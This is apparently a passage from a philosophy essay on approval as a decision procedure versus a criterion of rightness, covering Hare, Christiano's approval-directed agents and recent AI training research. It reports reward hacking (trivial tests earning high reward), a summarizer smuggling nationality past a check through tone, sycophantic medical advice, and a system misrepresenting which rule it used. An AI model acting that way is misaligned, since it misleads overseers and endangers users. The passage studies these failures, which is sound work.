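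Lack of time is one reason for relying on such principles. Hare makes them so firm because people under stress easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit their own interest. He says we too easily persuade ourselves that a lie that gets us out of trouble does us a great deal of good and others little harm. If we looked at the situation impartially, we would see that the indirect harm is much greater than the gains.

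Elstein (2013) explains in *Prescriptions and Universalizability* that a utilitarian has to care about the principle itself, because resolving to follow it is not enough. A utilitarian who cares only about utility has no reason to keep that resolution when breaking the principle seems to do more good, and someone who breaks their principles in every such case might as well not have any. Utilitarians also cannot hold firm only when their judgment is unreliable, because the weaknesses that distort judgment are often too subtle to notice.

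On Hare's view, well-brought-up people will sometimes do the wrong thing. He thinks that if educators added an exception to the principles they teach for each unusual case, the exceptions would lead people astray in more common ones. He calls moral upbringing a compromise, because pupils cannot make fine enough distinctions and teachers cannot predict what situations their pupils will face. He therefore separates the right act from the rational one, which is roughly the act most likely to be right given what the agent knows. A good person may even see that they ought, just this once, to let down their closest friend, and be unable to do it. Hare calls staying loyal in such a case wrong and irrational but done from the best of motives, much like the act of Parfit's Clare.

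Hare allows people to return to the critical level when two of their principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that they doubt whether their principles fit it. The most important use of critical thinking is to choose which principles to teach oneself and the next generation. This choice has to be revisited continually because the best principles change with circumstances. Critical thinking belongs in what Hare calls "a cool hour", when there is time to investigate the facts and no temptation to plead one's own case. But some conflicts of principle have to be resolved before such an hour is available. Hare has to choose between the picnic and the colleges that afternoon, with his children and his friend both expecting him.

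### Williams on holding both views at once

Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that the two levels could coexist in one mind. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he points out that a disposition such as loyalty includes ways of feeling and judging as well as acting. Loyal people value loyalty for its own sake, while the utilitarian looks at it from outside and values it as a means of producing useful acts. By the utilitarian's own argument, loyalty produces those acts only if loyal people do not see their own characters that way, but in Hare's theory the utilitarian and the loyal person are the same person.

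One reply is that people hold the two views at different times, relying on theory when they reflect calmly and on their commitments otherwise. Williams finds it artificial to suppose that deep commitments could alternate on a schedule with reflections so alien to them. To stay loyal under pressure, people would need some kind of "willed forgetting" of their earlier conclusions. He also doubts that anyone can assess their whole character from outside it, since they would be relying on that character's sense of what matters. Levy (1994), in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*, considers the suggestion that people avoid the contradiction because they are never vividly aware of both sides of it at once, but says that even if this works, it is "a sort of mystification".

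Hare replied in *Moral Thinking* that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is true of rules of thumb, which people apply only while this serves their goals. A commander who scatters his forces because that will win the battle has nothing to feel guilty about. But Hare wanted principles that people would feel bad about breaking even when they were right to break them.

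Elstein's better reply is that people do feel torn when they see that honesty or loyalty will do no good on some occasion, so a theory that predicts this conflict describes human psychology correctly. Knowing why a virtue is useful also need not destroy it. David Hume explained respect for property by its usefulness, and it is hard to believe that he lost his own respect for property as a result. Williams later explained that he meant nobody can see a situation as a loyal person does and, in the same thought, see loyalty as a mere means. He did not intend this as a psychological point. Elstein is willing to grant it but asks what is wrong with a divided outlook, since Williams has not shown that such an outlook is impossible or that an undivided one would be better.

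The Berlin case supports Elstein, because Hare knows exactly why his upbringing makes him feel guilty about lying and feels guilty anyway. But Hare also wanted firm principles to stop people from rationalizing, and someone who knows that a principle has exceptions can always claim that this is one of them. A person may feel equally guilty about a justified lie and a self-serving one, so guilt helps only by making every lie unpleasant enough that people lie only when they are very confident that they should. Neither side can settle by argument whether that is enough protection, because it depends on how strong the guilt is and how easily people become confident.

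### McDonough on how often principles conflict

Hare says well-chosen principles will rarely conflict. McDonough thinks they must conflict often, because any fairly diverse set of principles will pull people in different directions, and because Hare's own example of a conflict is an ordinary family outing. Many principles also take judgment to apply. "Keep your promises" is clear enough if I have promised to return your book today, but I can't work out from "be loyal to your friends" how much of an afternoon I owe a friend who visits unexpectedly.

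McDonough argues that Hare faces a dilemma. If the principles are rigid enough to help people resist temptation, they will fail in cases like these, and people will have to use critical thinking instead. If they are flexible enough to fit the cases, people need judgment to follow them, and Hare offers no method of judgment except critical thinking. McDonough quotes a later concession by Hare that nearly every act helps to form the agent's habits, so that we should end up applying act-utilitarian reasoning to "pretty well all our acts to some degree". People would then have to be archangel and prole at once. McDonough calls an education that aims at this schizophrenic, in the loose sense of a split personality.

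McDonough thinks the split is worst when the two levels openly disagree. In an example Hare took from Williams, a man who has escaped from a burning plane has time to pull out one other person, either his son or a surgeon who would go on to save many of the injured. Hare doubts that anyone would know enough to be sure of the surgeon's value, but says that even a father who did know would probably save his son, because he was rightly brought up to put his family first. McDonough thinks it is a serious flaw that the theory recommends an upbringing that leads the father to do what the theory counts as wrong.

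If Parfit is right about blameless wrongdoing, this result is uncomfortable but not contradictory. The complaint about frequency is more damaging, though McDonough overstates it. He notes that Hare lets people settle some simple conflicts intuitively when they feel sure that one principle matters more there, but he argues that such a choice makes sense only if it agrees with what critical thinking would conclude. On Hare's view, that is true of every intuitive choice. It is a condition for the choice to be right, and people can meet it without doing the critical thinking themselves. They could learn a sense of which duties usually come first, and educators could select that sense by its results, like any other disposition. Hare allows for something like this when he says that experienced people's principles may become too complex to put into words.

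Such people lose firmness, because someone who decides case by case how much loyalty they owe a friend has nearly as much room for self-serving reasoning as someone who calculates consequences. Hare's protection against such reasoning therefore works best for principles with clear boundaries, such as those against lying and killing, and less well for the looser ones people need most days.

### Upbringing and training

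Hare's theory is a closer model for training an AI system than Railton's or Parfit's, because it describes how someone deliberately produces a disposition. A selector compares possible dispositions by their results and instils one. In approval training, developers and their algorithms are the selector, and the disposition is the policy's tendency to answer in some ways rather than others. Like the principles of Hare's experienced people, this tendency may be too complex to state.

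The training objective also resembles Hare's test in form. Apart from the penalty for divergence, it averages over the training prompts, much as Hare weighs cases by their probability. Like acceptance utility, it scores the answers the policy actually gives rather than the answers a rule would require. But the score is predicted approval, whereas Hare's test is how close people come to acting as the archangel would, with everyone's interests counted equally.

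In Hare's account, the person who selects moral principles is normally the same person who follows them. People choose principles in a calm moment, live by them, and can reconsider them later if they work badly. The archangel with ordinary children is an exception, because he selects the principles and the children follow them. Even he teaches them as much critical thinking as they can manage, because he will not always be with them.

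## The different places approval can occupy in a trained system

Training an AI system has more separate parts than the upbringing Hare describes, and approval can play a role in several of them. Saying that a system "runs on approval" therefore leaves unclear which parts involve it.

Suppose a company is building the medical assistant from the emphysema case and hires doctors as overseers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its answers. Approval could play five roles in this system.

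| Role | Question | Approval fills the role if |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers' standard | What do the doctors go by when they judge an answer? | they favour answers they expect patients to like |
| Training signal | What selects the model's parameters? | training makes answers that the doctors favour more likely |
| Designers' test | How does the company decide whether it has succeeded? | it asks users whether they are satisfied |
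| Basis of action | What does the trained model act on? | the model predicts what will please and says it |
| Criterion of rightness | What makes an answer right? | an answer is right because someone approves of it |

Approval can fill any one of these roles without the others. It would be only the overseers' standard if the doctors marked answers by how much they expected patients to like them, but their marks went only to the marketing department and a program trained the model on confirmed diagnoses. It would be only the training signal if the company trained the model on the doctors' favourable marks, but the doctors judged answers by whether the patient would recover, the company counted patients who reached hospital in time, and the model learned to answer from the symptoms. The company could also train on confirmed diagnoses and use approval, measured by a satisfaction survey, only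 to decide whether the product had succeeded.

A model can also learn to seek approval when it is rewarded for something else. If the training questions came from medical students who already knew the diagnosis and hinted at it, a model that told each student what they hoped to hear would always give the correct diagnosis. A program that checked diagnoses would give it full marks. The same model would tell the emphysema patient that surgery may help, because the patient hopes for surgery.

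The company cannot assign the last role, because whether approval makes an answer right does not depend on whether anyone trained the system on approval.

Systems often use approval in more than one place. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, approval was part of the training signal and also a reason for the launch. When developers use approval both to train a model and to test it, people who are too easily pleased can cause a fault and then fail to notice it.

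### Hugh and Arthur

Most approval training puts approval in the signal and leaves open what the finished model acts on. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an agent that acts on approval by design. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

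$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a\big]$$

This is a decision procedure in the philosophers' sense. A goal-directed agent instead has its own aim, such as curing patients, and chooses whatever it expects to serve that aim. Christiano was looking for an alternative to such agents because, if they become as clever as people and have the wrong goals, those goals may shape the future.

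Hugh does not actually have to rate anything. If Arthur contained a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, Arthur could ask it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it.

Christiano tells Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, and Arthur acts on the approval he predicts Hugh will give. Hugh applies the criterion of rightness, but Arthur can follow the procedure without any view about what makes acts right. If Hugh is wrong about the consequences, Arthur can follow his procedure perfectly and still act wrongly.

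Even an overseer with the right criterion has to be careful about how he turns it into ratings. In one of the essay's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh should reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, and make the ratings reflect the stakes. For instance, Hugh could give 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. The detour would then have an expected rating of 0.995, higher than the 0.99 for crossing. Railton's objective consequentialism counts the act that is in fact best as right, so an overseer who accepts that criterion should not simply rate actions by whether they meet it.

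What Hugh gets to see also affects whether his way of judging determines what Arthur does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked this out using Newcomb's problem. An open box holds \$1,000. A closed box holds \$1 million if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take only the closed box, and is otherwise empty. Under evidential decision theory, the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the closed box, so taking that box alone is worth \$900,000 on average and taking both is worth \$101,000. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice count. The choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always yields \$1,000 more.

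Suppose the agent accepts one of these theories and the overseer the other. If the overseer scores the agent by how much money it made, the agent's theory determines the choice. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer must judge what that choice was worth, and an agent that wants a high score must choose as the overseer's theory recommends. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer must have the overseer assign scores before seeing the outcome. Hugh mostly does this because he rates actions, but Christiano also suggests letting him rate them with hindsight, which would let Arthur's theory partly determine the choice.

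### The weaker of the two

No procedure would earn higher ratings from Hugh than Arthur's. Christiano warns that this does not make Arthur's choices the best ones, because in chess Arthur should play moves that are actually good, "not moves that Hugh thinks are good". Suppose giving up the queen would win in twelve moves, but Hugh would not see this even after hours of study. Arthur may see the win, but he predicts Hugh would call the sacrifice a blunder, so he plays something else. We can call this a mistake because whether a chess move is good does not depend on Hugh's opinion.

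Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh, so his decisions can be only as good as the weaker of the two allows. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, because his oversight is hypothetical and leaves him free to do other things. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than would be practical in reality, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. In a game, he can rate small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. If he thought hard about each of billions of such steps, the whole system could play much better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor.

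These additions raise the limit, but they also move the ratings further from anything a real person has said. Christiano accepts that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care about different things, and he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. That makes the ratings easier to predict and trust, but it leaves the overseer not much wiser than the real Hugh.

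Something like the chess example happened in Go, when AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder until the game was over. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, think that an agent whose foresight came from human approval would find such a move difficult or impossible. They add that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the measure of success has flaws, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw, and people can't always tell which. Medical advice is more like this than like Go, so the limit that keeps Arthur from finding some brilliant moves also protects Hugh from strategies that exploit such flaws.

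### When Hugh makes mistakes

Christiano says that approval direction seems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after only a glance, Arthur will work half-heartedly and Hugh will soon notice, but Arthur won't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. An agent with a mistaken goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would change the goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding it. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of his cleverness will go unused.

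This is convincing for laziness but less so for errors that make bad actions look good. If the emphysema patient were the overseer, they would rate the surgery answer highly every time. Arthur would not be plotting anything, yet the patient would stay away from hospital and have no reason to suspect the advice. The mistake does little damage only if the overseer can see that something has gone wrong.

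Arthur may still have an internal goal. He might perform a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh's ratings. An agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might also find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano proposes applying approval to the steps of Arthur's thinking as well as to his actions. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly.

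Suppose Hugh overrates answers that sound confident. If Arthur searches for the highest rating, he will discover this and sound confident. If Arthur is instead approval-directed internally, he must first decide to look for phrasings that Hugh overrates, and Hugh would disapprove of that decision. Arthur therefore doesn't exploit the mistake, even though Hugh still makes it.

Approval cannot govern every step, because a program can't check whether Hugh approves each time it moves a number in memory. Checking would itself require moving numbers. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs have the same limit. At the lowest level, both kinds of program follow instructions or simple heuristics that a person or process selected because they usually lead to the desired behaviour. Railton answered the regress about deliberation in much the same way.

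A harder problem is that Hugh can misjudge steps in Arthur's thinking too. He would reject "find phrasings that Hugh overrates", but he might accept "make the answer sound more decisive", which could have the same result. Internal approval direction therefore works better against exploitation that Hugh would recognize than against a series of steps that each seem reasonable to him. Christiano thought the most important question for later research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

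### Searching for an approval-directed agent

In 2014 Christiano doubted that a black-box search could produce an Arthur. Such a search tries out candidate agents, measures their behaviour and keeps those that score well, without much insight into how they work. He thought there would be too little data about what people approve of. He also expected the search to produce agents that internally pursued the measure used to select them. An agent that earns the most approval in tests also may not seek approval elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximize their number of descendants even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

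Approval training today comes close to the method Christiano doubted, because it adjusts a model's parameters according to how its outputs score. It usually does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction improves the result. Christiano later added a note to the essay withdrawing his conclusion. He now thought that people could probably build approval-directed agents by powerful black-box search or by gradient descent, and his main priority had become either to handle this case or to understand exactly what stood in the way. The note mentions further work but does not answer his earlier objections one by one, so it is better evidence of his greater optimism than of a solution.

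### Consulting approval and being shaped by it

Arthur consults a prediction of Hugh's rating whenever he makes a choice, but a model can give answers that people approve of without doing this. In ordinary approval training, scoring is used to adjust the model's parameters and ends before deployment. Users then get whatever answers those parameters produce.

The difference matters when the overseers change their minds. Suppose the doctors realize that the surgery answer is dangerous. As soon as Arthur learns this, he predicts a lower rating and stops giving the answer. A model shaped by earlier approval may keep giving it until someone retrains it. Such a model might have learned to predict approval, but we can't infer that from how developers trained it.

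Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned an idea like Christiano's into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn long plans that nobody understands. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. In a situation $s$, training therefore favours the action

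$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, but the finished model doesn't have to consult anyone.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which earned it high rewards for bad code. With the method being tested, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training. Choosing the model with the higher training reward would therefore have meant choosing the one that wrote worse code.

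Farquhar and colleagues also compared ways for an overseer to decide what to approve. The most cautious overseer approves of a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task alone. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also wait for the real outcome and base approval on that, but this would turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

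Judging by outcomes did cause trouble in a second experiment, where a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When they based approval on a fixed model's decisions after it read the summaries, the model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Someone who cares only about consequences may therefore get better results by rewarding steps that look good in advance. However, this method has no effect on faults within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop an assistant from choosing single answers that flatter the user's beliefs.

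### Which parts of a system can be right or good

People call both the actions and the policies of trained systems ethical or unethical. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine which parts of a reinforcement learning system these words can describe. They distinguish rightness from goodness, and only goodness comes in degrees. They also discuss fittingness, which concerns whether an agent responds appropriately to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders responds fittingly if they give because people are dying, but not if they give to look good.

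Knoks and Slavkovik begin by treating the reward as the agent's self-interest. An action in a given situation is good for the agent if its reward is positive, and better than another action if its reward is higher. The action is right and fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy, which yields the most reward overall. An action with a negative reward can therefore be right if it leads to enough reward later. Policies can also be good, right or fitting.

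A reward cannot itself be right, because it comes in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik find it awkward to describe a reward as measuring how good an action is, or as giving the agent a reason to act. Smoking is good in one respect because it gives immediate pleasure and bad in another because it harms health, but a single number cannot represent the two separately.

By this account, if an agent's reward model scores the surgery answer highest, that answer is good and right for the agent, but only relative to that reward. What best serves an agent's interests may be morally wrong, so Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a moral standard needs its own reward function, separate from any that represents the agent's interests or other goals.

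Knoks and Slavkovik use this requirement to criticize an experiment with the video game Pac-Man, in which behaving ethically meant not eating ghosts. The researchers trained one policy on the game's points and another on rewards inferred from demonstrations of the desired play, and an algorithm switched between the two. The inferred rewards penalized eating ghosts but also favoured eating dots, so they mixed the moral rule with the aim of winning. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design with a separate reward function for each value, although they object that it ranks the values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but the welfare of others need not outweigh a promise in every situation.

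An approval score also combines several influences. The emphysema patient's thumbs-up may reflect politeness, clarity and hope about surgery, and nobody can recover the proportions from the score. With a separate moral score, a developer could record that an answer pleased the user but was wrong. But such a score only represents a moral standard, and whoever wrote it may have made a mistake. The standard also doesn't have to be a reward. The DeepMind researchers judged the code by tests they never used in training, and developers can likewise judge a model by a criterion that no part of the system contains.

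When Knoks and Slavkovik apply their account of fittingness to trained systems, it no longer distinguishes between reasons for acting. The donors in their example differ only in why they give, but they count a system's action as fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy, and a policy specifies only what the system does in each situation. One assistant might send people with a collapsed lung to hospital because of their symptoms, and another because it predicts that they will be grateful. As long as both give the same answers, they count as equally fitting. The developer may learn of the difference only when a patient would rather hear about surgery and the assistants' answers diverge.

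## The argument that approval can guide choices without making them right

A company may have good reason to let doctors' approval settle what its medical assistant says, even if nobody there thinks that approval makes an answer right. The argument runs as follows:

1. Something other than approval makes acts right.
2. In the situations the system will face, acting on approval picks the right act more often than any other available procedure.
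3. If that stopped being true, the people responsible for the system would stop relying on approval.
4. Approval may therefore guide the system's choices without being the criterion of rightness.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that we may use whichever available procedure does best by the criterion. Consequentialists accept this, but others would add that the procedure must not wrong anyone. For example, a company that predicted approval by reading patients' private messages might find the right answers and still wrong those patients.

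### One hundred decisions

Suppose the assistant faces 100 decisions, each between a right answer and a wrong one. It is right 90 times if it gives the answer the doctors approve of, and 75 times if it relies on its own estimate of what would be good for the patient. If all mistakes are equally serious and no better method is available, the company should have the assistant act on approval, even though ten of the approved answers are wrong.

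Someone who defines the right answer as the approved one cannot say this. By that definition, approval is right 100 times out of 100, whatever happens to the patients. The definition also misstates how often the assistant's own estimates are right. Suppose they are right in six of the ten cases where the doctors go wrong, and in 69 of the other 90. The definition counts those six as mistakes and the other four as successes, because the doctors and the assistant prefer the same wrong answer there. The assistant's own estimates then score 73 instead of 75.

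The doctors and the assistant disagree in 27 cases. If the company could send those to a specialist who always got them right, it would get 96 right answers instead of 90. Acting on approval alone would no longer be the best available procedure, and premise 2 would be false. But anyone who thought the approved answers were right by definition would see no reason to pay the specialist.

Railton's point about stakes implies that premise 2 should compare total harm when mistakes differ in seriousness. The doctors' ten mistakes do more harm in total than the assistant's 25 if each is more than two and a half times as harmful.

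### A criterion that nobody can check

Premise 1 fits the way developers already use human judgments. A developer may tell raters to prefer the less harmful of two answers. Their choices show which answer they think is less harmful, and they can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point by describing such judgments as derived from standards like harmlessness and denying that the judgments are themselves the target. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats people's preferences as evidence about what a system should do. It argues that a system that maximizes the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, but not necessarily with justice.

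Premise 1 does not hold for every request. If someone asks for a ringtone they will enjoy, their enjoyment is what makes a choice good. Even then, a thumbs-up on first hearing is only evidence that they will still enjoy it after a week of calls.

A critic may object that approval is the only standard designers can check in practice, so there is no point in discussing another. Designers might say that an answer is right if it leaves the person better off than any other answer would have, but nobody can measure that across millions of conversations.

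This is the old complaint about act-utilitarianism, and Bales's reply to it applies here too. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, defends a criterion that looks even harder to use. According to ideal observer theories, an act is right because an ideal observer, who in many versions knows everything, would approve of it. Critics had complained that ordinary people cannot take up such a viewpoint. Kawall answers that the theory is an account of what rightness consists in, and that people need not imagine being omniscient while deciding. We can also predict reactions without sharing a viewpoint, much as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. Critics who demand certainty about the observer's reactions demand more than most philosophers now require for any kind of knowledge.

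The reply defends premise 1 but leaves premise 2 without support. To get figures like 90 and 75, the company needs a sample of cases in which it has evidence besides approval. It might look up hospital records or phone patients a month later. This evidence is imperfect, since a patient who has recovered might have recovered sooner with different advice.

Premise 3 requires more of the sample, because the company has to notice when approval becomes less reliable. The premise applies Railton's counterfactual condition to whoever runs the system. Suppose approval was right 90% of the time but is now right only 75% of the time, and the company checks 20 answers. About one time in eleven, it will still find at least 18 right and conclude that nothing has changed. If it checks 100 answers, the chance of finding at least 90 right is less than one in a thousand. Even a large sample is evidence only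 about the kinds of answer it contains, and approval may become less reliable once a system searches for answers that people will approve.

For a single decision today, the argument would not need premise 3. If approval is the best guide available now, the company may use it now, even if it would foolishly keep using it after it stopped being the best. The argument needs the premise because a company adopts a procedure for many decisions at once. The premise also provides a way to test whether the company is sincere about its goal. If the company learned that approval had become a worse guide than the assistant's own estimates, but kept using it because customers were happy, it would be treating satisfaction as the goal, whatever it said about patients' health.

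### Roff's argument that criterion and procedure collapse

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) thinks reinforcement learning reunites the criterion and the procedure. Roff compares a learner that seeks the most long-run reward to a utilitarian who uses pleasure and pain as signals of what is good. Both try to maximize something non-moral that stands for the good.

Roff considers the reply that utilitarianism can be a criterion of rightness without specifying a decision procedure. According to Roff, critics often object that this version, like rule-utilitarianism, collapses into cruder act-utilitarianism. Rule-utilitarians tell us to follow the rule whose general observance does the most good. When breaking the rule on some occasion would do more good, they must either break it, like act-utilitarians, or keep it and be accused of "rule worship". Roff concludes that it is most coherent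 to treat maximizing as both the criterion and the procedure. Roff thinks a reinforcement learner treats maximizing this way, which makes it "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian".

The argument goes wrong when it relies on rule-utilitarianism. Rule-utilitarians hold that following the best rule makes an act right, so they have difficulty justifying the rule when breaking it would do more good. Someone who follows a rule only as a procedure can admit that following it was wrong on that occasion, as the company does about ten of its hundred approved answers. The company would face a dilemma only if it knew which ten were wrong, but then it should use the better procedure that this knowledge makes available. Even if rule-utilitarianism collapsed into act-utilitarianism, the distinction between criterion and procedure would remain, since Bales drew it while defending act-utilitarianism as the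 criterion.

Roff also moves too quickly from maximizing reward to utilitarianism. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being, and Roff agrees that utilitarianism is not egoism. But Roff's example of an agent who acts rightly as an individual is someone who jumps a queue because they value their own time more highly. A utilitarian would also count the time of the people behind them. A learner's reward is whatever number its designers supply. If they reward it for each thumbs-up, it maximizes thumbs-ups and gives no weight to the emphysema patient's lung. Maximizing reward doesn't by itself make a learner utilitarian, because its designers would also have to make the reward measure total well-being.

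Roff's discussion of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, is hard to reconcile with the collapse. Roff says that a hack is permissible from the agent's perspective and bad only relative to external value judgments, such as what the designer wants. But if a high-reward action can be bad by some standard other than reward, we can accept that standard as our criterion while the learner keeps maximizing reward. Roff also denies that an agent ought to pursue an objective just because it has worked out what the objective is. That is a good reason to keep the criterion separate from what the learner maximizes.

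Roff is right that the field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse a decision procedure with a criterion of rightness. Engineers speak of "value functions" and of agents that "ought" to maximize them, which can easily lead people to treat a high score as a moral achievement. One of Roff's examples is a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. An assistant that drew up detailed plans for the pinching would match this user's values perfectly and win the user's enthusiastic approval, but the people pinched with its help would have a legitimate complaint.

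### When following a standard means violating it

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) prove in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* that people can fall short of some standards even when they use them without error, though the usual causes are ignorance and carelessness. They call a standard an axiom, meaning anything that divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. A decision has three parts: a situation $x$, a rule $f$ and an outcome $y=f(x)$. The rule specifies an outcome for every situation, including those that never arise.

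Their smallest example has two situations and two outcomes, which allow four rules. In medical terms, the rules might be these:

| Rule | Patient with chest pain | Patient with a cold |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | hospital | hospital |
| $f_2$ | hospital | rest |
| $f_3$ | rest | hospital |
| $f_4$ | rest | rest |

A hospital board might want the assistant to handle chest pain by the cautious rule $f_1$ and colds by the relaxed rule $f_4$. Under these instructions, every patient with chest pain goes to hospital and every patient with a cold rests. But an assistant that always produces these outcomes is following $f_2$, which the board never accepted for either kind of patient. If the board checks which rule the assistant used, it will find that every decision violates the same instructions that determined it. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox.

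A procedure that chooses a rule to suit the situation is itself a rule, different from the ones it chooses between. Abramowitz and Mattei give Black's rule for voting as a more realistic case. If some candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it uses the Copeland rule, which goes by head-to-head results. Otherwise it uses the Borda rule, which gives candidates points for their places on each ballot. Suppose a hiring committee uses Black's rule, though one member insists on the Borda rule. No candidate beats all the others, so the Borda winner gets the job. The chair can truthfully say that the Borda winner won. But if the chair says the committee used the Borda rule, the member may wrongly infer that it would have done so whatever the ballots had been.

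Abramowitz and Mattei prove that no such paradox arises when an axiom settles every outcome and concerns only the rule, or only the situation and the outcome. Act-consequentialism avoids the paradox because it concerns only the situation and the outcome. It compares an act with the others open to the agent, regardless of how the agent chose it. The ten wrong answers in the company's hundred therefore result from the doctors' mistakes rather than from the paradox, and an assistant that could apply the criterion itself without error would avoid them.

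The paradox can be a problem for people whose criterion also concerns how the agent made the choice. Someone might hold, for example, that medical advice is right only if the adviser reached it by considering the patient's interests. An overseer who sees only questions and answers cannot apply this criterion. Training on such data cannot teach it either, because two axioms may allow the same answers to every question but differ on which decisions are acceptable. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that a model trained only on situations and outcomes can never learn to tell such axioms apart, even from data that cover every situation.

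Asking the system for an explanation may not help. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers one candidate to another, the group ranking must place that candidate higher; the order of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter may dictate the result. Suppose three observers each insist on a different pair of these conditions. According to Abramowitz and Mattei, for any set of ballots, a system could find a result and justify it to all three by telling each observer about a different rule that meets that observer's two conditions, even though it used none of these rules. Because the system's results always respect unanimous preferences, the rule it did use must break one of the other two conditions. At most one of the observers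 would therefore accept that rule, although all three approve of the result.

### As the overseer learns more

One response to misplaced approval is to find a better overseer. The emphysema patient liked the answer about surgery, but a doctor reading the same conversation might not, and a doctor who had also seen the patient's chest scan almost certainly wouldn't. We can imagine an overseer who knows every relevant fact and has unlimited time to think. As overseers got closer to this ideal, their approval would match the right answer in more than 90 of the 100 decisions in the example, and eventually in all of them. We could then no longer tell by counting mistakes whether the overseer's approval was still evidence of rightness or had become its definition.

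In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates compares being loved with being carried. A thing is carried because somebody carries it, and similarly an answer is approved because somebody approves of it. This doesn't settle Socrates' question, which here is whether a perfect overseer approves of an answer because it is right or the answer is right because the overseer approves of it.

Ideal observer theorists give the second reply. As Kawall explains, they hold that the observer does more than reliably detect a rightness that acts already have. *Position* (2026) describes a related view about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which aims AI at what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, knowledgeable and united. The criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want, so if this improved humanity endorsed some well-meant deception, an AI that followed the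 proposal would deceive. *Position* would instead make honesty a constraint that no wish, however well informed, can override.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason anyone who gives the second reply has to improve the observer. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery will show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, adding knowledge to an overseer seems to make sense only if there is already a right answer for the overseer to find.

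In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the view that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if well informed. He replies that there is another reason to inform someone, which is to give them an accurate idea of what each option is like. For example, to find out which ice cream you like best, you might cleanse your palate between flavours and vary their order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions help you learn what each flavour is like to eat, without assuming that one is best regardless of whether you like it. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

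Sobel's example does show that a better-informed overseer's being preferable doesn't settle whether approval is evidence. We also have to ask what the information is about. The tasting tells you about an experience you will like or dislike, and the test is meant to find out which. A chest scan tells the doctor about somebody else's lung. The doctor's approval of an answer has no effect on the lung, so it is hard to see how it could make the answer right.

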